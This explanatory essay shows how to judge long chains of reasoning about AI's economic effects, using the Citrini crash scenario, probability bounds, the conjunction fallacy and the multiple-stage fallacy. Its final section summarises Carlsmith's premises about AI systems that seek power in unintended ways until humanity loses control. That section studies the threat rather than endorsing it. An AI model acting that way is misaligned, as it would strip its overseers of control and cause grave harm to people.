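# Why it is hard to say where an economic argument about AI goes wrong, and what "it would not happen that fast" proves

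## What does a chain of economic reasoning about AI look like?

Many arguments about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy are chains, meaning that they reach their conclusion through a series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. In one example, AI systems get better at office work, so firms employ fewer office workers. The workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, so other firms sell less. Borrowers who have lost their salaries fall behind on their loans, and lenders fail.

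Readers of such an argument often find each step plausible and the conclusion incredible, but can't say which step is wrong. Many settle for the reply that "it would not happen that fast." Whether that reply answers the argument depends on what kind of fault the chain of reasoning has.

The best-known recent example is Citrini Research's essay *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), in which improvements in AI lead to mass white-collar unemployment and a financial crash within about two years. Readers need a few terms from logic and economics to follow it.

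### Terms

A link is one step in a chain. It has the form "if the earlier steps happen, this one follows", so a person can accept a link without believing that what it describes will happen. For example, someone may agree that restaurants would suffer if a third of well-paid office staff lost their jobs, and still think mass layoffs unlikely.

The conditional probability of a link is its probability given that all earlier links have held. This can be very different from the probability of the same event taken alone. People with excellent credit records and large deposits rarely default on their mortgages, so a sharp rise in their defaults by 2028 looks unlikely. But if a great many of them have already lost half their income, the same rise looks fairly likely. Judging the mortgage link as part of a chain means assuming that those incomes have already been lost.

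Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. If a manager loses her job and cancels a $30,000 kitchen renovation, aggregate demand falls by $30,000 unless someone else spends more. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. A waiter who spends $90 of an extra $100 has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.9. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. If an economy earns $100 and $56 goes to workers, the labour share is 56%. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms and households. A program that drafts contracts is available from the day of its release, but it has diffused only once ordinary law offices use it.

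### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a small independent firm that writes for investors, published the essay on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, a technology investor who supplied the idea. The essay is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on the crisis, and it includes invented headlines about real companies. The story divides into eight links.

1. Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software with little supervision, improve sharply in late 2025. A competent developer can now reproduce the core of a mid-priced business software product in weeks. Corporate customers use that possibility as a threat, and one of them renews a contract at a 30% discount.

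2. Firms cut white-collar staff. The companies that AI threatens most cut hardest, because they have to protect their profits. The cuts also spread from firm to firm: ServiceNow, which sells software by the user, loses 15% of its licences at any client that dismisses 15% of its workforce, and then dismisses 15% of its own.

3. The savings buy more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Better AI makes the next round of cuts possible.

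4. Consumer agents remove the margins of intermediaries. From early 2027, AI assistants shop around on behalf of their users without waiting for a request. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums that they earned from customers who renewed out of inertia. Commissions for buyers' estate agents fall from 2.5–3% to under 1%, dozens of cheap rivals undercut the delivery company DoorDash, and payments move away from cards and their 2–3% fees.

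5. Displaced workers spend less and push down other wages. A product manager on $180,000 spends six months looking for work and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, in competition with people who were already driving. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession.

6. Software loans default. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, has grown to over $2.5 trillion, and much of it went to software companies on the assumption that their subscription income would last. Some of the lenders' money comes from life insurers, and so from the retirement savings of ordinary households. When regulators tighten the rules on these assets, the insurers must raise capital or sell into a falling market. Markets crash in November 2027.

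7. Prime mortgages weaken. The borrowers have high credit scores and put 20% down, but the lenders assumed that their incomes would continue. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle, and late payments are rising in the cities with the most technology and finance jobs.

8. Policy arrives too late. Tax receipts run 12% below the official baseline because the government mostly taxes work, just as more households need help. Congress is still arguing over two bills to support them.

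At the end of the story, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Mortgage delinquencies are still well below their 2008 levels, but in the fictional memo the fall in shares could reach around 57% if the mortgage market cracks.

The argument is less linear than a numbered list makes it look. Better AI, staff cuts, AI purchases and weaker spending form a circle, since firms whose sales are falling buy more AI to protect their margins. Consumer agents lower profits by a separate route, so the circle could continue even if DoorDash survives. The software defaults follow from lost software revenue, and the mortgage trouble follows from lost salaries. The link about late policy assumes only that no response comes in time to interrupt the others. So refuting some links weakens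 the argument much more than refuting others, depending on their place in it.

Citrini Research calls the circle a feedback loop with "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, the cause tends to correct itself. When builders put up too many houses, for example, construction slows, interest rates fall and construction picks up again. The budget in the third link is meant to show why poorer firms would not slow this loop by buying less AI. The company's AI spending has quadrupled while its total bill for staff and AI has dropped from $105 million to $90 million, so a firm that is short of money has a reason to buy more AI.

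That is a decent answer for a single firm, but it covers little of what might act as a brake elsewhere in the economy, and the total loss depends heavily on those brakes. Suppose each round of job losses causes a further round *r* times as large. The total loss is then the first round multiplied by 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total is twice the first round, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times the first round. The losses have no limit within the model only if *r* reaches 1. "No natural brake" therefore amounts to a claim that *r* is at least 1 and stays there. The stories of the product manager and the software contract don't establish the value of *r*, and a reader can find both entirely believable while thinking that *r* is 0.3.

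Citrini Research opens the essay by calling it "a scenario, not a prediction". It says the essay is meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investor's phrase for unlikely outcomes with very large losses, and that some of what it describes certainly won't happen. An improbable ending therefore doesn't make the essay a failed forecast, and because the ending is given no probability, the amount of detail isn't evidence that it is likely. Shah was more willing to forecast in his own name. According to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*, he expected that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5% over the following 18 months, and he suggested that governments consider taxing windfall gains from AI.

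### The market's reaction

The essay came out on a Sunday, and the social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821 points, or 1.7%.

It is uncertain how much of that was due to the essay. The Associated Press report on the day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), gave two causes: President Trump had raised his new import tariffs from 10% to 15% over the weekend, and investors were continuing to sell companies that AI might undercut. It did not mention the essay. A CBS News report carried by WCBI, *Dow closes down more than 800 points*, described fears for white-collar jobs as "stoked in part" by the essay. The market columnist James DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary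 reason for the selling.

The individual share prices are more informative than the index. The essay named DoorDash, ServiceNow and the fund manager Blackstone, and the journalist Josh Barro noted in *Good Things Are Good* that the companies it named fell especially sharply. A tariff on imports is an unlikely reason to sell shares in a food delivery app like DoorDash. But other AI news was also moving prices. Choe linked losses across cybersecurity companies, including a 9.8% fall at CrowdStrike, to a new security tool from the AI developer Anthropic. The essay probably hurt the companies it named and played some unknown part in the wider fall. The economist Paul Krugman reached a similar conclusion in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, while cautioning that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

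Even if the essay had caused the whole fall, that would be evidence of how nervous investors were in February 2026, not that software defaults lead to a mortgage crisis. The fall was also separate from the larger sell-off of November 2026, which Sinkewicz (2026) reported on the 20th of that month in *Wall Street suffers historic losses*. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) connected the November sell-off to doubts about whether AI companies would make money and how they would finance their data centres. Citrini's worry was nearly the opposite, that AI would succeed beyond expectation.

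### Five ways a chain can fail

People who dislike the conclusion of a chain of reasoning usually look for a false step. A false step is one of five possible faults, and the other four are easier to miss.

A false link is a step that doesn't follow even when everything before it has happened. A possible example is the step from "a developer can build a delivery app in weeks" to "DoorDash's margins disappear". A delivery business also needs restaurants, couriers and someone to handle refunds. Citrini Research's scenario covers the couriers, who use dashboards that show jobs from twenty or thirty platforms at once. But if the rest of the business protects DoorDash's margins, cheap software won't remove them, however much time passes.

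Sometimes a step in the chain depends on a premise that nobody has argued for. In the scenario, a 2% decline in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without) by 3–4%. The essay also puts white-collar workers' share of such spending at roughly 75%. If the 2% who lost their jobs had been average spenders for their group and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. For the decline to reach 3–4%, the layoffs have to fall mainly on the highest earners, or people who still have jobs have to cut back out of fear. The scenario includes both. But if AI mostly replaced junior staff, the same number of job losses would reduce spending much less. A reader who accepts that "displaced workers spend less" may not notice that they have also accepted an assumption about which workers are displaced.

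An omitted counter-force is an effect of the same events that works against the conclusion. Every link in the chain can be true and the conclusion still be false, because the chain follows only one of the consequences. Krugman raises a counter-force when he argues that large productivity gains would lower prices, which would raise the real income of everyone who still has a job and let them spend more. He allows an exception if the losers have so much debt that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence of this. Axios names another possible counter-force, aggressive action from Washington once unemployment rises.

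Links can also be plausible individually but very hard or impossible to combine. In the Citrini scenario, AI makes output boom while household consumption, some 70% of the economy, shrinks. Each is easy to imagine, but the national accounts record every unit of output as somebody's spending (statisticians treat unsold goods as investment by the firm that made them). If output holds up while households spend less, some other buyer has to spend far more. The scenario has technology companies spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, which is a huge sum for an industry but small beside the spending of American households. It also has the economy shrinking by 2027, which eases the conflict, yet the memo of June 2028 says that the output "is still there". A reader who checks each link separately will miss this problem, because it arises only when the links are combined.

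Finally, a link may be true but slower than the chain requires. Axios doubts that companies could cut staff as rapidly as the scenario assumes. If the cuts take ten years, June 2028 passes without a crisis, and the dated version of the story is wrong. Whether the crisis would still come later depends on how many of the affected workers retire or find other work in the extra years, whether lenders stop making thirty-year loans against salaries that look shaky, and whether Congress passes one of its bills. The objection "it would not happen that fast" identifies a slow link, but on its own it doesn't answer any of these questions.

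Critics can look for the same five faults in a second, more hopeful argument. In this one, AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which does the research faster still, until the economy grows at many times its historical rate. Like the first, this argument for explosive growth describes a feedback loop, and critics reply that things would not move so fast.

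## How can every step look right when the conclusion looks wrong?

A reader can be right to find every link in a chain of reasoning likely and the conclusion unlikely, because small doubts add up. Suppose each of the eight links in the Citrini scenario has a 0.9 probability of holding, given that the earlier links hold. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the real argument is partly circular, but treating it as a straight chain of equally likely links keeps the arithmetic simple. The probability that all eight hold is then 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43, so the whole scenario is less likely than not.

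The story's probability depends heavily on how likely each link is. With eight links at 0.95 each, the story has a probability of 0.66, and at 0.8 each it has a probability of 0.17. Few people can tell whether they find a claim 80% or 95% likely, yet over eight links that difference determines whether the story will probably happen.

The links don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, because each probability already assumes that the earlier links held. People who misuse the method often forget that condition. The 0.43 is also only the probability of this particular chain of events. A crash could happen in other ways, so its probability is at least 0.43.

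### What a valid argument guarantees

Readers often judge each premise of an argument separately, without assuming that the earlier ones are true. Eight probabilities of 0.9 judged this way don't determine the probability that all eight premises are true, but they do set a minimum. The rule for finding it is named after the logician Ernest Adams, who stated it in terms of uncertainty, which is one minus the probability. In a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Eight premises at 0.9 have a total uncertainty of 0.8, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966, while Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty*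 (1995) credits Adams with recognising why the result matters.

Edgington explains this with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths represent the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true. Each further premise can reduce the overlap by at most its own uncertainty, which is 1 minus its probability. A conclusion that follows from the premises is at least as probable as all of them being true together.

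A raffle shows how the probability that eight premises are all true can fall as low as 0.2 when each has a probability of 0.9. Ten people hold one ticket each, and one ticket wins. For each of tickets 1 to 8, the statement "this ticket loses" has a probability of 0.9. But all eight lose only if ticket 9 or ticket 10 wins, which has a probability of 0.2. The probability is this low because no two of the eight statements can be false at once. If eight such premises all came from one witness who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the probability that they are all true would be 0.9.

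The floor of 0.2 is therefore a worst case, and an unusual one. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, pointed out that it requires premises that depend on one another to an extreme degree, whereas people usually think of premises as separate pieces of information. They also noted that when an argument contains conditional statements, we can multiply probabilities instead of adding uncertainties, which is why the chain of conditional links comes out at 0.43.

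Adams and Levine were particularly interested in arguments with more premises than they need. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 who call themselves Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, but the conclusion that at least 600 are would still hold if a couple of dozen reports were wrong. Economic arguments can also have spare premises. Suppose a conclusion depends on three premises, each with a probability of 0.9. If it needs all three, its probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.7. If it needs one of them and either of the other two, the guarantee rises to 0.8, because both alternatives would have to fail. The Citrini scenario has two routes to lower profits, cheap software and consumer agents, and a critic who refutes one of them removes less than an eighth of the argument.

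None of this applies to an argument that isn't valid. In Edgington's example, Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, so Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If they play tennis instead, with the same probabilities of Mary beating John and John beating Sue, nothing follows about Mary and Sue, because Sue may have a style of play that Mary can't handle. An economic argument that leaves out a counter-force is like the tennis example, because even if all its premises are probable, they don't give the conclusion any particular probability.

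### Why the faulty link is hard to find

Suppose a reader learns that the eight-link chain will fail, but not where. The chain first breaks at link *i* if all the links before it hold and link *i* fails, which has a probability of 0.9^(*i* − 1) × 0.1. Dividing that by 0.57, the probability that the chain breaks anywhere, gives the chance that it first broke at link *i*. The table shows this chance for each link, both in this chain and in a second one whose fifth link has only a 0.5 probability of holding.

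| Link | Chance of the first break here, all links at 0.9 | Chance of the first break here, fifth link at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 14% | 11% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 43% |
| 6 | 10% | 4% |
| 7 | 9% | 4% |
| 8 | 8% | 3% |

In the chain of equal links, the later links have lower figures only because an earlier one has often broken first. Even for the first link, the odds are more than four to one that the break came somewhere else. A reader who asks of each link whether it is the one that broke should answer "probably not" eight times, despite knowing that the chain fails. Critics will naturally attack different links, and their disagreement is no evidence that the chain is sound.

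A false step is easier to find when the doubt is concentrated in one link. The fifth link in the Citrini scenario is the claim that displaced workers spend less and push down other people's wages. If a reader decides this claim has only a 50% chance of being true, it accounts for 43% of the cases where the argument fails, as the first false step, more than three times the share of any other link. The share also depends on the weak link's position: it would be 66% at the start of the chain and 31% at the end. Asking someone to "name the false step" is fair when one step is much weaker than the rest, but there may be no good answer when the doubt is spread evenly.

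How sure such a reader can be that the chain fails depends on how the links are related. If the eight links are separate claims, each true or false regardless of the others, the reader can be certain that at least one is false and still give each a probability of 0.82. If each link is instead conditional on the earlier ones, certainty that the chain fails lowers the first link from 0.9 to 0.82 but lowers the last to zero, because once the first seven have held, only the eighth can fail. The eighth link in the Citrini scenario is that policy arrives too late. A reader who is certain that the story won't happen as told must therefore believe that, after mass layoffs, a market crash and trouble in prime mortgages, Congress would be sure to act in time. Few people are that confident in Congress, so they should call the story improbable rather than impossible.

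### The preface and the failed experiment

Authors face the same situation when they finish a book. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in his latest book. Because readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he also believes that this one contains at least one error. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each is reasonable, and he would be foolish to drop the one about errors. Makinson tentatively suggested judging single beliefs separately from sets of beliefs, so that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since the writer would have to change some of his beliefs to make the set rational and has no idea which ones.

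The difficulty largely disappears if belief comes in degrees, as Edgington argues it does. Suppose the book contains 300 statements, each 99% likely to be true, and the errors are independent. The chance that the book has no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The writer can consistently be 99% confident of each statement and 95% confident that at least one is wrong, and he has no reason to delete any of them. Likewise, it is sensible to say "I believe every step and I don't believe the ending" if "believe" means "find likely", though it sounds confused if belief is all or nothing.

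In physics, the same difficulty arises after a prediction has failed. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem discussed Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly in water. Something in Newton's system was therefore wrong, but the measurements did not show whether it was the projectiles or the assumptions about how water acts on them. Duhem concluded that an experiment can refute only a group of hypotheses. According to *Holism a Century Ago* (Brenner, 1990), he first published the idea in 1894.

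The group includes assumptions that nobody meant to test. Duhem's other example is an experiment by O. Wiener, who thought he had refuted a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep the claim if they changed their assumption about which form of energy determines the light's intensity. If June 2028 passes without a crisis, a defender of the Citrini scenario could similarly keep the idea that AI layoffs cause financial crises and give up the assumption that household savings hide the damage for only two or three quarters.

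Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one. An economic scenario falls between the patient and the watch. Its steps are dated events, so observers in 2028 will be able to check whether software companies defaulted and whether prime borrowers missed payments. Those checks will greatly narrow down where the argument went wrong. But if firms dismiss many people and spending holds up anyway, economists will still have to work out whether the cause was savings, new jobs or lower prices.

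### When disbelief in the conclusion is a good reason

People who reject a conclusion without finding the faulty step are reasoning in a way that philosophers associate with G. E. Moore. Sceptics argue that we can only go on how things appear, and that things would appear exactly the same to a brain in a vat whose experiences came from a scientist. They conclude that nobody knows that they have hands. Moore replied, in effect, that he was surer that he knew he had hands than he was of the sceptics' premises, so one of the premises had to be false.

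His reply is as valid as the argument it answers. If premises together imply a conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. Logic doesn't settle which to give up, which depends on what has better support. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asked when someone may refuse to be swayed by an argument that is "flawless as far as one can tell", and when refusing is dogmatic.

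Kelly defended a version of Moore's reply. The sceptic needs a general principle about evidence or knowledge, and anyone who accepts it must give up an enormous number of particular judgements, such as "I know there is a table in front of me". Philosophers often abandon a general principle because of a single counterexample, so they should also abandon one that conflicts with thousands of ordinary judgements, even if it looks convincing by itself.

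Rinard makes the most useful criticism in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, asking what it means to call the denial of a conclusion more plausible than the premises. If it means more plausible at first sight, the rule is unreliable. For example, it seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones, until one learns that mathematicians compare infinite sets by pairing off their members, and that every whole number pairs with its double. If it means actually more worthy of belief, the person has only restated that they reject the conclusion and still has to give a reason.

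Rinard also denies that many judgements must outweigh one principle. A gambler who expects tails after every run of heads has made hundreds of judgements that conflict with the principle that earlier tosses of a fair coin don't affect later ones. Once he understands the principle, he should give up all those judgements, because they came from one confusion. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argued on other grounds that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails.

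Rinard has the stronger case in this dispute, at least for economic arguments. Finding a conclusion incredible is a reason to reject it only if that reaction has independent support. An engineer can reject a design for a wheel that turns forever without fuel before finding the fault, because the conservation of energy has passed tests on machines of every kind and applies to untried designs too. The conflict in the Citrini scenario between booming output and shrinking household consumption gives a reader similar grounds for saying that its claims don't all fit together, without deciding which of them is false.

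A reader who makes Moore's move can't lower the probability of the whole story without lowering the probability of at least one link, even if they don't know which one is faulty. If outside evidence puts the Citrini story at 5%, the eight conditional probabilities have to multiply to 0.05, so their geometric average is about 0.69. At 1%, the average is about 0.56, only a little better than a coin toss. Someone who started by giving every link 90% and ends by giving the whole story 1% has become much less confident in the links. How far outside evidence should move a forecaster is a separate question.

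In one respect, a long chain makes the move easier than Moore supposed, because a critic only has to show that the chain is more likely to fail than to hold at every link. Moore compared the denial of the conclusion with each premise separately, and Rinard likewise takes an argument to be as strong as its weakest premise. That is nearly right for a short argument with strong premises. But the chain of eight links, each with a probability of 0.9, has a 0.57 probability of failing, which makes its failure less credible than any single link but more credible than all eight together.

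The move begs the question when the only reason for disbelief is that nothing like the conclusion has ever happened. AI caused no collapse in white-collar employment in the twentieth century, but firms then had no AI that could do the work, so even someone who accepts the Citrini argument would expect no collapse in that period. Decades without such a crisis are many observations with a single explanation, much like the gambler's hundreds of judgements. Dismissing explosive growth merely because growth has always been moderate has the same problem. If the acceleration depends on AI that can do AI research, past economies lacked its supposed cause.

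History is more useful when the supposed cause was also present in the past. Earlier machines also put people out of work, so total spending afterwards is evidence about whether displacing workers weakens the economy. That history is much weaker evidence about what happens to insurers once software looks for cheaper policies without being asked.

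## Can detail make a scenario too convincing, and can splitting it make it too weak?

Citrini Research's memo describes a product manager who ends up driving for Uber, a software contract that a client renews at a 30% discount, and house prices that fall 9% in Seattle. These details make the crisis easy to picture, but they can't make it more probable, because each is one more thing that has to happen. House prices in Seattle could fall for many reasons, so a fall caused by AI layoffs can't be more likely than a fall for any reason. People who rate the more detailed statement as more likely commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

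Splitting a story into steps can cause the opposite error. A critic who lists enough steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen. The same reader could find the Citrini scenario too convincing when reading it as a memo and then dismiss it too easily after splitting it into eight steps.

### How detail raises belief

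The best-known test on professional forecasters is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension in the same year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high even though the combined outcome required more to happen.

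Students made the same error about floods. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. The higher figure can also be defended, because the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the experiment can't show which group came closer to the truth. A scenario can legitimately raise a reader's estimate in this way. Someone who had never considered that lenders rely on software developers' salaries learns something from the Citrini memo. But they should then consider a crash by any route at least as likely as a crash by this one.

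The defence doesn't cover cases where one person compares both statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, yet 58% chose it. When the question combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the share fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore came from the connection between age and heart attacks, which made the two facts feel like one explanation.

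That result is a problem for anyone who reads economic scenarios, since they consist of causal connections. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. The first probability is usually higher, and it raises people's estimates of the second. A reader of the Citrini memo can easily answer whether prime mortgages would suffer if well-paid borrowers lost half their income. The reader's confidence in that answer may then carry over to the question of whether both things will happen.

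Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine a result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such studies and found that people became more confident of a possibility after explaining or imagining it. He argued that people explain or imagine a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. A memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a crisis is meant to be read in the same way.

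The wording of the question strongly affects the size of these effects. In another version of the heart attack survey, students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. When students also had to estimate the share of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When the question asked how many men out of 100, it was 25%, and with both changes it was 11%. A reader can apply this to a scenario by imagining 100 versions of the next two years, counting those in which unemployment passes 10%, and then counting how many of those also have prime borrowers who stop paying.

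Some psychologists think part of the effect comes from how people understand words such as "probable". If so, it should disappear when people bet money and no such word is used. Tversky and Kahneman let students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was the sequence red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence occurs every time the longer one does, so it is the better bet. But the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of those who played for a real $25 prize chose it.

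Training helps a little. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave participants in a four-year forecasting tournament less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common errors of judgement. The training improved the accuracy of their forecasts by 6–11% over a control group. This overall gain doesn't show how much of the conjunction fallacy remains after training.

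### When people imagine many futures

Someone who believes one vivid story too much could try imagining several others. Consultants sell companies this exercise as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years collecting political forecasts from experts, tried it on some of them and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*.

One exercise concerned the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the simple question added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness between the two sides. Exactly one of these scenarios could happen, so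 the probabilities should still have added up to 1.0, but they added up to 1.58 on average.

Tetlock called experts "foxes" if they drew on many small ideas and distrusted grand theories, and "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything. Foxes usually forecast better, but they did worst in this exercise, giving probabilities that added up to 2.09 instead of 1. When they then had to adjust the figures to add up to 1, they didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. In *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that in a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, experts raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen, and the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

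Suppose someone gives the break-up of a country a 10% chance, then lists eight ways it could happen. None seems impossible, so they give each one 4%. The total is now 32%, although nothing about the country has changed. Someone who reads about an AI crash, then an AI boom, then a decade in which AI makes little difference could likewise find all three fairly likely. Adding up the probabilities exposes the mistake, provided that the list covers every outcome and the outcomes don't overlap.

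The mistake is harder to fix than to find. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts also gave different total probabilities depending on how finely a question divided the possibilities. Training in a standard method of comparing hypotheses didn't make them more accurate. Mathematically adjusting each analyst's figures so that they added up properly, and then combining the figures of different analysts, cut the average error by 61%. Tetlock's foxes adjusted their figures without combining them, and that wasn't enough to restore their accuracy.

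### How splitting lowers belief

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver described six stages that Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates and the endgame around the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

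Trump won the nomination, but one result can't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, since 2% events do happen. The odds along the way are better evidence. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. If the two remaining stages had each been a coin toss, his chance would have been 25%. People who had watched him pass four stages no longer thought the last two were even bets.

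The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy has three parts, and any one of them can make a forecast wrong.

The most important mistake is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets, and they are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The probability that all 100 are blue is one in three. Someone who multiplies one third by itself 100 times gets a number close to zero, because they have forgotten that if the first sweet is blue, the rest must be too. Silver knew the rule and may have meant his six probabilities to be conditional. But it is hard to imagine in August how much you would have learned by March from four victories. If Trump could win the early states, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had in mind, and would be stronger in the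 later stages too.

Splitting a scenario can also make it look too unlikely because people are reluctant to use very high probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and someone divides it into 24 steps that must all succeed. A cautious person might give each step 0.95, but the product is only 0.29. To get the correct 0.9, each step needs an average of about 0.996, and few people would be willing to give such a high figure 24 times. Readers who know how often experts are overconfident may find this hardest, because they have learned to distrust such figures.

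The remaining ingredient is ignoring other routes to the outcome. A step belongs in the multiplication only if the outcome requires it. Silver's sixth stage covered a possible fight at the convention, but Trump arrived with enough delegates to avoid one.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) shows that the error could be detected before the result was known. Each of the 17 candidates had to get attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If the same method gives each of them a 2% chance, the total is 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. Tetlock's experts made the opposite error about Canada. Moderate probabilities for each of many alternatives add up to too much, whereas moderate probabilities for each of many steps multiply to too little. In both cases, people's figures stay too close to the middle.

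### Two estimates about AI

The two best-known attempts to put numbers on a long argument about AI have both drawn this criticism. One is about catastrophe, and the other is about how soon AI could do most human work.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) assigned probabilities to six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that pursue goals; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in these ways and cause great damage; (5) some of this power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put the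 probability that all six are true at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

A small change in the inputs is enough to produce a revision that sounds this large. Six probabilities with a geometric average of 0.61 multiply to 5%, and raising that average to 0.68 brings the product to 10%. Anyone would find it hard to tell by introspection which of the two averages describes their view of a typical premise.

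A sceptic of the low figure can also object that the premises aren't independent. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will probably think both that AI is hard to control and that an uncontrolled system could take over quickly. If AI does prove hard to control, that supports the whole outlook, so the estimate for a takeover should rise too. A group of AI systems might also take control away from people even though each system behaved as its makers intended, so the disaster doesn't depend on the premise about badly behaved systems. Carlsmith noted that AI could cause existential catastrophes in other ways, so his 5% wasn't meant to cover them all.

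How to divide the argument into steps is also a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses closely related claims but divides them differently. For example, it lists as a separate precondition that AI systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training. A more drastic change is to split up the good outcome instead of the bad one. Suppose six things must all go right for people to stay in control of AI. Someone who gives each of them the same 0.61 probability will conclude that the chance of staying in control is 5% and the chance of losing it is 95%. Both calculations are correct, and their inputs look equally modest. At most one of the lists can consist of steps that are all necessary and have sensible probabilities, and only an argument about the steps can show which.

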